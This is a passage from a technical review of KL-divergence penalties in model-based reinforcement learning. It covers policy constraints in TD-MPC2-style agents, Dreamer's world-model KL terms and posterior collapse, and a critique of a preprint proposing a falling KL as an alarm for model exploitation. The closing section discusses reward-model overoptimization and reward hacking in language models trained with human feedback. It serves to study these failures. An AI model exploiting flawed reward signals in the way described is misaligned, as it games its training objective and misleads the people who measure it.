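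Chang and colleagues' own agent, MRS.Q, leaves the policy unconstrained and uses the lowest of ten value estimates, which directly counteracts overestimation. MRS.Q had the best score on both versions of HumanoidBench, but it also differs from TD-MPC2 in other ways. Adding only the ten-estimate minimum to TD-MPC2 raised the score on the version with hands by 0.11, half the gain from TD-M(PC)².

### Forward or reverse KL

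PO-MPC always regularises its policy with the reverse KL from the learned prior. Serra-Gomez and colleagues varied only the KL used to train that prior on stored plans. Suppose two stored plans for similar states are normal distributions over an action, centred on −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Minimising the average reverse KL over the two plans gives a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The forward KL gives the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.51, wide enough to include both plans.

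Serra-Gomez and colleagues describe the reverse KL as settling on one of the planner's preferred actions. In this example it settles on an action between them that neither plan favours, because the loss compares the prior with each plan separately. The difference in width does fit their results. The forward KL found a stable solution sooner on the stair task at low weights, where exploration helps. The reverse KL did better on simple balancing, which needs precise movements. Each result comes from three runs.

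The evidence on using the forward KL for the policy is mixed. Lin and colleagues tried a version that imitates recorded planner actions, with more weight on those of higher value. It reduced overestimation but could make training unstable, and it performed worse than TD-M(PC)². BOOM combines a similar forward-KL term with TD-MPC2's usual objective. PO-MPC with a weight of 1 had a higher average score than BOOM on all 14 tasks where Serra-Gomez and colleagues compared them, but the agents differ in more than the direction of the KL. Of the three constrained agents in Chang and colleagues' tests, BOOM was the weakest on tasks with hands and the strongest on tasks without them.

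Wang and colleagues' paper gives the forward KL as BMPC's loss, but Serra-Gomez and colleagues report that the public code uses the reverse KL and that the choice noticeably affects performance.

### Errors that the constraint leaves in place

Cloning does not make the value function accurate. *DPMPC* (Ye and Elsheikh, 2026) measured value errors against the planner's real return at three points in training on humanoid running. BMPC's average error fell from 82% to 55%, then rose to 76%, while BOOM's fell from 69% to 29%.

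Ye and Elsheikh attribute the value errors they report for BMPC and BOOM to the policy's normal distribution. Planning twice from the same state can lead to two different good actions, and a single normal distribution cannot represent both. Their agent uses a diffusion policy instead and estimates values more accurately. However, the reported errors also include mistakes in estimating the policy's own return, so the normal distribution may explain only part of them.

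The KL term limits only the policy, so the planner can still exploit the world model's errors. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) point out this risk in *EfficientTDMPC*. When the planner acts on such an error in the real environment, it collects data that can correct the error.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues made three changes to TD-M(PC)² to make the planner more cautious. One of them penalises a plan when several estimates of its final state's value disagree. The full agent raised the average score from 98 to 387 on hard balancing and from 199 to 466 on hurdles, with a 19% success rate on each. Removing only the disagreement penalty cut the scores to 206 and 296, and the success rates to zero. Scores varied greatly between the three runs, but the results suggest that uncertain value estimates can still lead the planner to choose poor plans after the policy has been tied to it.

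Refreshing old plans adds another risk. BMPC replans from stored states and trains the policy to imitate the new plans, but never executes them. If one of them exploits a model error, the policy may copy the exploit without producing any real data to correct it. Evers and colleagues therefore penalise uncertain returns when they refresh plans for tasks that can end early, such as those where a robot can fall.

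## What does the KL term inside the world model control?

A KL penalty on the policy compares it with another policy or with a planner's choices. The first three Dreamer agents minimise a KL divergence when they train the world model, but that divergence compares two estimates of a hidden state and doesn't include the agent's policy.

### Two estimates of the hidden state

A single video frame rarely shows everything that matters, such as how fast a ball is moving. Dreamer's world model, the *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM), therefore keeps a hidden, or *latent*, state with two parts. The first part, h, is a memory that a recurrent network updates from the previous latent state and action. The second part, z, is random and describes what the memory alone cannot settle. At each recorded step the model computes two distributions over z:

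posterior: q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

prior: p(zₜ | hₜ)

Here xₜ is the new observation, which is an input to the posterior but not to the prior. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, in which z consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Other networks reconstruct the image and predict the reward from h and a z drawn from the posterior.

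An imagined rollout starts from the posterior state of a recorded step. After that there are no new observations, so every later z comes from the prior. The policy learns from these states, so a poor prior makes the simulation it trains in less accurate.

### The loss and its two KL parts

DreamerV3, from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trains its world model to minimise

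L = L_pred + 1.0 · L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep,

L_dyn = max(1, KL(sg(q) ‖ p)),

L_rep = max(1, KL(q ‖ sg(p))).

The prediction loss L_pred covers the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. The *stop-gradient* operator sg treats its input as a constant. The dynamics loss L_dyn therefore changes only the prior's side of the comparison, moving it towards the posterior. The representation loss L_rep changes only the posterior's side, making it easier to predict. The two losses always have the same value, as *HarmonyDream* (2023) points out, and differ only in which side receives their gradients.

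Suppose a new frame shows a fireball. The posterior gives "fireball" a probability of nearly 1, but the prior gave it only 10%, so the KL divergence is about ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Training can reduce this divergence by making the prior better at predicting fireballs, which improves the model, or by making the posterior stop encoding them, which removes them from the model.

*KL balancing* trains the prior towards the posterior more strongly than it pulls the posterior towards the prior. Early in training the prior is poor, and pulling the posterior towards it would discard useful information. DreamerV2 therefore gave 80% of the KL loss's weight to training the prior and 20% to regularising the posterior. DreamerV3 uses weights of 1 and 0.1, a ratio of ten to one.

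### The one-nat floor

The max in each loss implements *free bits*. When the divergence at a step is below 1 nat, the loss equals the constant 1, which has zero gradient. The KL terms then train neither the prior nor the posterior at that step, and only the prediction loss has an effect. Hafner and colleagues added this floor to prevent a degenerate solution in which the latent state is trivial to predict but contains too little information about the image.

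*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes the original form of free bits, in which each latent variable has its own KL floor, removing the incentive to switch any of them off. Dreamer applies a single floor to the sum of all the variables' divergences, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies for its own Dreamer agents. Some variables can then go unused as long as others carry the information.

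The floor also leaves some prediction errors uncorrected. If the prior predicts the rest of the frame perfectly, the KL terms stop training it on the fireball once it assigns the fireball a probability of 37%, because ln(1/0.37) is about 1. A fireball that always appears in that situation could then be missing from 63% of imagined rollouts, and a policy could learn that the situation is fairly safe. In practice the prior may keep improving, because training on similar frames changes the same network. But the floor applies at every step. A prior that assigns 37% to what happens at each of 15 steps would reproduce the whole sequence only about three times in ten million.

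### Varying the two weights

Hafner and colleagues tested KL balancing on 55 Atari games, using a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2. Without it, the median score fell from 1.64 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is a professional human player's score. The average score relative to the human world record, capped at 1 for each game, fell from 0.25 to 0.16. Balancing improved scores on 44 games and lowered them on 6, with 5 ties.

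In tests of DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, the KL objective was the most important of the agent's robustness techniques, ahead of rescaling the returns. Hafner and colleagues explain that detailed 3D scenes need strong regularisation of the posterior to remove irrelevant detail, while games in which single pixels matter need weak regularisation. Combining free bits with a small representation loss let them use the same weights everywhere.

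Burchi and Timofte (2024) ran the most detailed test of the two weights. Their agent, *MuDreamer*, is a variant of DreamerV3 that learns its latent state without reconstructing images. They varied the weights on 20 simulated control tasks, with three training runs per task.

| Weight on training the prior | Weight on regularising the posterior | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 713.5 | 824.3 |
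| 0.95 | 0.05 | 784.7 | 849.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 673.7 | 845.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 603.9 | 694.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 601.1 | 790.2 |

A small weight on the KL term that pulls the posterior toward the prior worked best. With a weight of zero, the losses spiked during training, probably because the posterior was unconstrained and the prior could not learn to match it quickly enough. With a weight of 0.2, the latent state lost details such as the floor pattern and the robot's shadow. These details were irrelevant to the tasks, but the KL term can remove relevant ones in the same way. The best weights may differ for an agent that reconstructs images, since reconstruction also trains the latent state to keep information.

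All these experiments vary the KL terms and show that they strongly affect real return. None compares predicted with real return, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from less model exploitation.

### What the term leaves unconstrained

Dreamer computes both KL losses on recorded sequences, using only the recorded actions. The losses are therefore the same for a policy that repeats those actions and one that always takes an action missing from the data. A reverse KL penalty towards the recorded behaviour would be infinite for the second policy.

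DreamerV3 regularises its policy separately, with a small bonus for acting at random. This is equivalent to a weak reverse KL penalty towards a policy that chooses every action with equal probability. Like the fixed normal distribution in Byravan and colleagues' agent, that policy does not depend on the data.

The world model's KL term can still reduce exploitation indirectly, because a better prior has fewer errors near the recorded data. When the agent learns online, the dynamics loss also trains the prior on recordings of exploits that failed in the environment.

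Even on recorded actions, the loss measures only one-step prediction. The memory h at each step comes from posterior states, which earlier observations have already corrected. In a rollout, the prior predicts from its own earlier predictions instead. *Biased Dreams* (2026) therefore treats rollouts from the prior alone separately from one-step predictions that start at posterior states.

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, measured what can be lost between the posterior and the prior. They trained an RSSM with both KL losses on 96,000 frames of expert driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. They also trained a small classifier to detect obstacles from the posterior state and applied it to imagined states. Its score is the probability that it rates a random sequence with an obstacle above a random one without, so 0.5 is chance. The classifier scored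 0.85 on posterior states, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15. Disagreement among five prediction networks, which the planner used as its measure of uncertainty, scored only 0.52.

Without direct access to the obstacles' coordinates, the car drove a route with three obstacles three times and never avoided one. A planner is unlikely to avoid an obstacle that fades from its rollouts. But the evidence comes from a single trained model, and some of the decline may occur because imagined states differ from those the classifier was trained on. The test without coordinates also removed six driving aids at once, so the fading signal may not be the only reason for the failures.

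### Three reasons for a low value

Suppose the posterior always identifies what happened and the prior gives every outcome its true probability. The average KL is then

−Σ p ln p,

summed over the possible outcomes. This is the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of how random it is. A perfect model therefore has a high KL in a very random environment and a KL of zero in a fully predictable one.

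*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) adapts DreamerV3 to two-player games with hidden information, giving the world model both players' actions. One game was a five-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid for point cards that appear in a fixed order. Nothing is left to chance, so a perfect model has a KL of zero. The trained model recovered the rules almost exactly, but a KL near zero partly reflects how easy the game is to predict.

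Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, is much less predictable. Each player first gets a private card. There are 30 equally likely deals, so a perfect model's KL is ln 30, or 3.40 nats. Later a public card appears, with four possibilities, so a perfect model's KL is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Holeček and Lisý trained each version below ten times. The last column gives the distance between the predicted and true probabilities of chance events, on a scale from 0 to 2.

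| Version | Weight on prior | Weight on posterior | KL at the deal (ideal 3.40) | KL at the public card (ideal 1.39) | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3's weights | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
| Tuned | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.9 | 1.45 | 0.1 |
| No pull on the posterior | 0.1 | 0 | 3.45 | 2.4 | 0.63 |

At the public card, a lower value can mean a more accurate model. The tuned version's 1.45 is close to the ideal. The third version's 2.4 is too high because its prior spreads probability over latent states that don't match any real card.

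At the deal, the model with the lowest KL has discarded information. With DreamerV3's weights, the latent state often failed to record which cards the players held. A vague posterior is easy to predict, so the KL fell to less than half its ideal value. This is a partial *posterior collapse*, in which the posterior moves towards the prior and the observation adds little. The first two versions also have the same KL at the public card, although the first predicts chance events much less accurately overall. This ambiguity makes the KL harder to use as a warning of exploitation.

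A model that collapses can have a lower total loss than a perfect one. With weights of 1 and 0.1, a perfect model has a KL loss of 1.1 × 3.40, or 3.74, at the deal. A model that ignores the cards avoids most of this loss, so its total loss is lower if its extra prediction errors add less than the amount avoided. Holeček and Lisý prove that this can happen in some environments, including for standard single-agent DreamerV3. Their tuned weights cut the perfect model's KL loss to 0.37, so ignoring the cards reduces the loss by much less. Free bits don't solve the problem, because they protect information only up to the floor. Holeček and Lisý used a floor of 0.2 nats here, but even a floor of 1 nat would leave 2.4 of the deal's 3.4 nats unprotected.

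The damage also made the policies weaker in play. With DreamerV3's weights, a perfect opponent could beat policies trained partly in the model more easily than policies trained without a model. The tuned version did much better, and the version with no pull on the posterior was the worst late in training. Holeček and Lisý expect collapse to do less harm in Minecraft or Atari, where chance events rarely have many distinct outcomes that decide the game.

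### Holding an updated model near its earlier version

The version that did not pull the posterior toward the prior failed because the prior could not keep up with the changing latent states. A policy that takes a world model's internal features as input can have the same problem while the world model is still learning. *WAM-RL* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL term to limit how much these features drift.

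Qian and colleagues' system has a world model that generates video of what the robot should do next, and an actor that turns the model's internal features into movements. The actor is trained in a simulator and earns more reward when the resulting video matches the prediction, while the world model continues to train on successful attempts. According to Qian and colleagues, training both at the same time without a constraint is severely unstable, because the features change and the actor can no longer use them.

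They therefore keep a frozen copy of the pretrained world model and penalise departures from its features. The features are plain numbers without probabilities, so Qian and colleagues treat each one as the mean of a normal distribution and estimate its spread from the training data. The penalty is the KL divergence of the updated model's distribution from the frozen copy's. As with the robot controls earlier, moving a feature by one standard deviation adds 0.5 nats if the spread stays the same. This method penalises distance from a single earlier model, unlike robust methods that plan for every model within some KL distance.

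The table gives success rates on two sets of simulated robot tasks.

| Training | LIBERO-Object | Watering plants (RLBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained system | 68% | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning for the actor only | 78% | 18% |
| Full WAM-RL | 82% | 22% |

The full method beat actor-only training by four percentage points on both, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term because the actor-only runs used a different reinforcement-learning method and left the world model unchanged. The choice of reward also affects performance. On the watering task, success rates ranged from 16% to 21% across four ways of comparing predicted with real video. Qian and colleagues report no run that removes only the KL term, so they describe the instability it should prevent without publishing measurements of it.

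This term addresses a mismatch between the actor and the features it receives. That is a different problem from model exploitation, to which the actor in WAM-RL is less exposed because it learns from movements carried out in the simulator. The penalty could even preserve an exploitable error, since it resists helpful changes to the pretrained model as well as harmful ones. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that it limits how much the world model can adapt. In WoVR and VLAW, by contrast, much of the benefit came from letting the world model change in response to the policy's own attempts.

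## Can a falling KL warn of exploitation?

Khassanov (2026) argues in *When the World Model Lies* that a falling KL can warn of exploitation. The preprint reports that the KL divergence between DreamerV3's posterior and prior collapses about 50,000 environment steps before the policy begins to exploit the world model. Monitoring this KL would take almost no extra computation, because DreamerV3 already calculates it during training. But the published numbers don't support the claimed lead time, and a good world model should also produce a low KL on recorded data.

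### Imagined reward in a maze

In the AntMaze benchmark, the agent controls a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk through a maze. According to *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025), the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing elsewhere. An agent that rarely reaches the goal has very little data on what earns a reward.

Khassanov trained DreamerV3 on a medium-sized maze with five random seeds and compared the average reward in imagined rollouts with the average reward in the recorded experience replayed for training. The preprint calls the difference the exploitation gap. The table gives means over the five runs. The runs differed little, with standard deviations of at most 0.12 for the gap and 0.08 for the KL. The last column is the imagined reward divided by the replayed reward.

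| Steps | Imagined reward | Replayed reward | Gap | KL (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 | – |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.098 | 0.65 | 50 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.392 | 0.35 | 50 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 0.788 | 0.22 | 67 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 1.182 | 0.18 | 67 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 1.470 | 0.15 | 50 |

The policy's return in evaluation stayed below 0.05, so the rising imagined reward did not reflect real success. The low return also makes it unlikely that real improvement caused the gap between imagined and replayed reward. Real improvement would open such a gap because the replayed data include attempts by earlier, weaker policies.

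The size of the gap is harder to interpret. If the figures are averages per step, an imagined reward of 1.50 is higher than any reward the maze can give. DreamerV3's reward predictor could produce such a value, since its output range extends into the hundreds of millions. But if the replayed reward averaged 0.030 per step, even a ten-step episode would have a return of 0.30, far above the evaluation return. So both columns are probably sums over several steps, and their ratio means little unless both cover the same number of steps.

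Khassanov also tested a version of the maze with frequent rewards, where the gap stayed below 0.05. This supports the view that the problem comes from too little reward data. With THICK, a hierarchical world model that updates part of its memory only occasionally, the gap was about 3.7 times smaller but did not disappear. Khassanov concludes that the mechanism does not depend on the architecture, but the THICK result is much weaker evidence, because THICK is also built on a recurrent state-space model like Dreamer's.

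### When the alarm would go off

Khassanov proposes to intervene when the KL falls below 0.5 nats, and elsewhere uses a gap above 0.1 to trigger a response to exploitation. Linear interpolation between the rows of the table shows the gap passing 0.1 at about 101,000 steps and the KL falling below 0.5 at 150,000. The alarm would therefore come 49,000 steps late, whereas the claim was that it would come early by almost exactly that amount. The gap would by then have grown to about 0.25.

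Whether the KL gives early warning depends on how onset is defined. If exploitation begins when the gap reaches 0.39, the KL leads by 50,000 steps, and if it begins at 1.0, the lead is about 204,000. An alarm at 0.82 nats would also have come 50,000 steps before the gap passed 0.1. But a threshold chosen after seeing the curves doesn't show that the KL can forecast exploitation. The table's rows are also 100,000 steps apart, too far to establish a 50,000-step lead, so that claim must rest on more frequent measurements than the table contains.

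The ratio of imagined to replayed reward doesn't show when exploitation began either. The preprint reports a ratio of about 50 at 500,000 steps, but it was already 50 at 100,000 steps and higher in between.

### Two curves that both follow training

The main statistical evidence is a correlation of −0.91 between KL and the gap, with p < 0.001. The correlation across the six rows of the table is −0.86. It is −0.95 if each KL value is paired with the gap 100,000 steps later, so −0.91 is about what a lag of 50,000 steps should give. However, the number of training steps correlates with the gap at 0.99, which makes it a better predictor of the gap than KL.

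Any quantity that falls during training will correlate negatively with any quantity that rises. Comparing the changes from row to row removes most of this shared trend. In the first 100,000 steps, the KL fell by 0.35 nats and the gap grew by 0.10. Between 300,000 and 400,000 steps, the KL fell by only 0.04, but the gap grew by 0.39. Over all five intervals, a larger fall in KL went with slower growth in the gap (the changes correlate at +0.72). Pairing each fall with the gap's growth in the next interval gives a correlation of −0.12, which is close to zero. Five intervals are too few to rule out a relationship, but the −0.91 correlation seems to come mostly from the shared trend.

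The p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks. Six independent points with a correlation of −0.91 would give a p-value of about 0.01, so the published p-value must be based on more measurements, presumably taken more often in the same five runs. Successive measurements from one run resemble each other, so an ordinary significance test, which treats them as independent, will overstate the evidence.

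A KL that falls during training is normal. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) plotted the same KL for an agent learning a small grid-world puzzle, and it fell steadily as the world model learned. In *DreamerV3-XP*, Bierling, Pasero and colleagues (2025) took a lower KL as a sign of more reliable imagined rollouts. They changed DreamerV3 to replay recordings more often if they had high returns, badly reconstructed images or inaccurate value estimates, and this lowered the dynamics loss on all five tasks they tried. They used only one or two seeds per task, but their reading is the more natural one, because the robot in AntMaze moves under largely predictable physics and a good model of it should have a KL near zero.

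Khassanov's explanation is that a low KL means the model is overconfident. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom results give this some support, since their controllers did worst in the real game when the model had almost no randomness. But the KL doesn't measure confidence, because a prior that confidently predicts the wrong outcome has a very high KL once the observation arrives. The prior's entropy would measure confidence more directly, although it would also be low for a correct model of a predictable maze.

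The dense-reward runs could provide a simple check, because they used the same kind of maze and robot and their gap stayed closed. If the KL also fell in those runs, as it would through ordinary learning, the fall would have been a false alarm. Khassanov's summary of the findings does not include the KL for those runs.

A falling KL cannot warn of exploitation when the world model is frozen, because the average KL on a fixed set of recordings cannot change. DiWA's policy, for example, exploited its frozen model when Chandra and colleagues removed the cloning term.

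### The three proposed remedies

Khassanov suggests three responses, of which only one uses the KL. It raises the weight on the dynamics loss, the part of training that moves the prior towards the posterior, whenever the KL is below 0.5 nats:

β = β₀ + α · max(0, 0.5 − KL).

A low KL means that the posterior and prior already agree on the recorded data. Raising the KL weight in response is meant to tighten the link between them, but it lowers the KL further, which raises the weight again, up to a maximum of β₀ + 0.5α. The errors that matter in AntMaze are probably false rewards in imagined states, and this loss is computed only on recorded states.

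DreamerV3's free-bits floor would also prevent most of the effect, because a larger weight changes nothing at steps where the KL is below 1 nat. If the KL averages 0.5 nats, at most half of the steps can exceed 1 nat, and if it averages 0.15, at most 15% can. Khassanov's summary does not mention a different floor. The KL column is not the clipped loss, because the clipped loss never goes below 1.

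A low KL might instead indicate posterior collapse. In that case the KL weight should probably be lower, as it was in Holeček and Lisý's tuned version for Leduc poker.

The next proposal trains five separate reward predictors and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the imagined reward:

r̃(s) = r(s) − λ · (standard deviation of the five predictions).

This acts on the reward, which is the right place if false rewards are the problem, but it works only if the five predictors make different predictions for those rewards. They would all learn from the same few successes, and might all generalise from them in the same wrong way. Hafner and colleagues also set the output weights of DreamerV3's reward predictor to zero at the start of training, because random weights can produce large predicted rewards and delay learning. Five predictors with this setting would start with identical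 predictions of zero reward for every state.

Bierling and colleagues instead used disagreement about rewards as a bonus. Their agent seeks out states whose predicted rewards vary between models, and the resulting data can correct the predictions. The gains were modest. A penalty, by contrast, steers the policy away from a doubtful reward, so an agent that learns online may never find out whether the reward was real.

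The remaining proposal takes effect when the gap exceeds 0.1. It replays recorded steps more often the more wrong the reward predictor is about them, with a sampling probability proportional to |r − r̂| + ε. Khassanov describes it as a reactive complement to the KL alarm, which is supposed to act before exploitation becomes visible. By the interpolation above, however, this proposal would take effect about 49,000 steps before the KL alarm.

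Replaying rare successes more often can make a reward predictor too optimistic. Suppose one recorded step in 1,000 has a reward of 1, ε is 0.01, and the predictor cannot distinguish successful steps from the others. It would learn to predict 0.001 everywhere under uniform sampling, but about 0.026, or 26 times too much, under the proposed sampling if nothing corrected for it. A predictor that can recognise the goal would be much less biased. Dreamer 4's designers avoided this kind of bias by training the world model's predictions only on an unfiltered sample of play.

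According to the preprint, the three measures together would reduce the gap about 14-fold at 500,000 steps, to roughly 0.1. Khassanov marks this reduction as model-predicted, with validation still under way. Khassanov's abstract for another record of the work on Zenodo, a research repository, repeats the original findings but adds no test of the remedies, so all three are still proposals.

### Surprise at a real observation

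Researchers have had more success treating a *high* value of the same KL as the warning. When the posterior differs sharply from the prior, the latest observation was not what the model predicted. This KL is usually called *Bayesian surprise*.

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2 agents on ordinary games and simulated robots, then altered the environment without retraining. To avoid having to choose a threshold by hand, they compared the surprise with a limit that the model recalculates for every observation. With h for the model's memory, h₀ for an empty memory and x for the new image, they treat the observation as normal if

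KL(q(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)) ≤ KL(q(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)) − KL(q(z|h,x) ‖ q(z|h₀,x)).

The left-hand side is the surprise, and the right-hand side is how much closer the model gets to its full estimate with the image alone than with neither image nor memory. In a well-trained model, the memory should predict the frame well enough to keep the surprise below the right-hand side.

The method's false alarm rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment tested. An earlier ensemble-based detector had rates of 17% to 43% on the Atari games. The table shows selected results from altered environments. The delay is the average number of steps between the change first becoming visible and the alarm. The last column is the chance that a random altered observation has a higher KL than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

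| Environment and change | Delay (steps) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars become invisible | under 0.01 | at least 0.99 |
| Walker, higher friction | 5.9 | at least 0.99 |
| Seaquest, altered gravity | 45.8 | 0.95 |
| Boxing, one-armed boxer | 52.6 | 0.71 |
| Quadruped, lower damping | 89.8 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped, higher damping | 112.9 | 0.51 |

The KL can therefore detect altered physics as well as altered images, but not reliably. The failures on the quadruped matter most for model exploitation, because exploitation also involves wrong transitions between states that may look normal.

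A further experiment links surprise to training coverage. In a grid world with a door, the agent learned to walk from left to right and hardly ever saw the far side of the doorway. When the researchers disabled the goal, the detector mostly reacted to the unfamiliar view of the door. An alarm counted as correct if it was caused by contact with the disabled goal, and 49% of the detector's decisions were correct. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised this to 91%. In the first version, the detector was wrong about the goal but had found a gap in the training data, which is useful for finding exploitable regions of a model.

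Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, applied the signal to broken sensors. In two simulators, for driving and for robot navigation, they found that DreamerV3's surprise grew roughly in proportion to the noise they added. Their agent looks for the combination of sensors that gives the lowest KL and ignores the rest. It coped better with failed sensors than agents without this selection, in tests where at least one sensor always worked. (They also report a 7% gain in the quality of generated video, but that method uses reconstruction error instead of the KL.)

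This rule assumes that the model is right and the surprising sensor is wrong, but in model exploitation the model is wrong. If the model predicts that a robot can pass through walls and the real camera shows a collision, the camera image will be surprising, and an agent that discards surprising inputs could discard the evidence against its model.

### Why the signal is missing from imagined rollouts

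Every latent state in an imagined rollout comes from the prior alone, so without a real observation there is no posterior to compare it with. Decoding the imagined state into a picture and feeding that back to the model would not help, because the picture comes from the same model. If a fireball wrongly vanished in the rollout, it would be missing from the decoded pictures too, and they would still be consistent with each other.

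Signals that do exist inside a rollout can be misleading. *Biased Dreams* tested Dreamer-style world models on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. It compared 50-step imagined rollouts with the results of the same actions in the simulator. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, an ensemble of five prediction networks disagreed strongly at first, but the disagreement soon dropped to its normal level while the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing.

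They suggest that the rollouts drift towards familiar latent states, where the networks agree, even if the real robot would have ended up elsewhere. These states also tended to have high rewards, because the data came from a policy that had learned to do well. Imagined rollouts systematically overestimated reward, although one-step predictions from states informed by real observations were accurate. These tasks gave frequent rewards, so Khassanov's finding that dense rewards suppress the gap entirely does not seem to hold in general.

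An agent that learns online eventually observes what its new policy does, but averaging the KL over all its stored experience can hide a high KL on the newest steps. According to Bierling and colleagues, DreamerV3 samples its stored experience uniformly. If it has stored 500,000 steps, and the KL is 3 nats on the latest 10,000 and 0.1 on the others, the overall average is 0.16 nats, about the same as in the last row of Khassanov's table. An offline agent has no experience from its new policy, so it cannot calculate the KL on that experience before deployment.

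### How to test the alarm

A fair test would define exploitation in advance. *Biased Dreams* offers a good starting point because it compares predicted and real rewards for the same actions from the same states. Onset could be the first time that a rollout's predicted return exceeds its real return by a set margin in several successive checks. Researchers would choose the alarm's KL threshold on one set of training runs and apply it unchanged to another, in both sparse-reward and dense-reward mazes. They would then report how often the alarm gave useful notice, how often it came late and how often it went off without exploitation. It should also perform better than an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps.

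The runs should record the unclipped KL every few thousand steps, separately for old recordings and for the newest episodes before the model trains on them. Checking whether the KL falls on old recordings would test Khassanov's idea, and checking whether it rises on new episodes would test whether surprise indicates that the policy has moved into regions the model predicts badly.

Two control conditions would separate exploitation from ordinary learning. In the first, the world model keeps training while the policy stays fixed. The KL should fall, but the policy cannot adapt to the model's errors, so any alarm is false. In the second, the policy keeps training inside a frozen model. Exploitation can then grow while the KL on old recordings stays constant, and only the KL on new episodes can change.

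Testing the proposed remedy requires a separate comparison of three groups of runs. The first would raise the dynamics weight when the alarm goes off, the second would raise it by the same amount at a random time, and the third would keep it unchanged. Each group should include runs with the one-nat floor and runs with a much lower one. If the random increases reduced the gap just as much, the benefit would come from the larger weight rather than the alarm.

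## When does a KL penalty on the policy fail?

A KL penalty on the policy limits how far behaviour moves from a reference, whether or not the move is an improvement. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about language models trained with automatic answer checkers. A small divergence can therefore do a lot of harm if the world model's errors are huge, if slightly different actions lead to very different states, or if the reference itself is unreliable.

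Much of the evidence comes from language models trained against a *reward model*, a network that learns from choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. In that setting only the reward can be wrong, because adding a word to a text simply produces the text with that word added. A world model can also predict the next state wrongly, so these findings only partly apply to world-model reinforcement learning.

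### Optimising a learned reward too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model trains against a reward model for longer and longer. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and supplied the "true" score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them. When the language model trained against one of the smaller models, its true score rose, peaked and then fell. The curve closely followed

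true score = d (a − b ln d), with d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The peak comes where ln d = a/b − 1.

Adding a KL penalty left the true score at any given divergence about the same. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

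Later results are more favourable to the penalty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that using several reward models conservatively reduced the decline in performance during reinforcement learning, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without the penalty, stopping all of them early based on their win rate during training. The win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model against reference answers rose from 26.3% to 44.2% without the penalty and to 52.8% with it. If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, the difference should have been much smaller.

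The same rise and fall can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well.

More data should allow a larger divergence, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the allowance grows very slowly. In their theory, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

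σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. At p = 0.01, a thousand comparisons support a budget of 3.0 nats and a million support 9.9. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain by only 80%.

Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score grew roughly with √(ln M), although a curve in ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The theory explains why the gains level off, but not why they reverse, because the proxy in the proof is the exact expected reward given the data, and maximising that does no harm on average. The numbers also don't apply directly to world models, which learn from recorded transitions instead of comparisons.

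### Huge errors on very rare events

Suppose an event would happen in one episode in a trillion (10⁻¹²) under the reference policy, and the model overrates the return of such an episode by 1,000,000. Under the reference, this error adds only a millionth to the average predicted return. A policy that causes the event in one episode in a thousand adds 1,000. Its KL divergence from the reference over the whole episode is

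0.001 ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

At β = 1, the penalty removes 0.02 from a false gain of 1,000. Under the rule derived earlier, an error outweighs the penalty when it exceeds roughly β ln(1/π_ref). Keeping the event's probability below half would therefore require β above 36,000. With β that large, a genuine gain of 1 would change the odds between two actions by only 0.003%.

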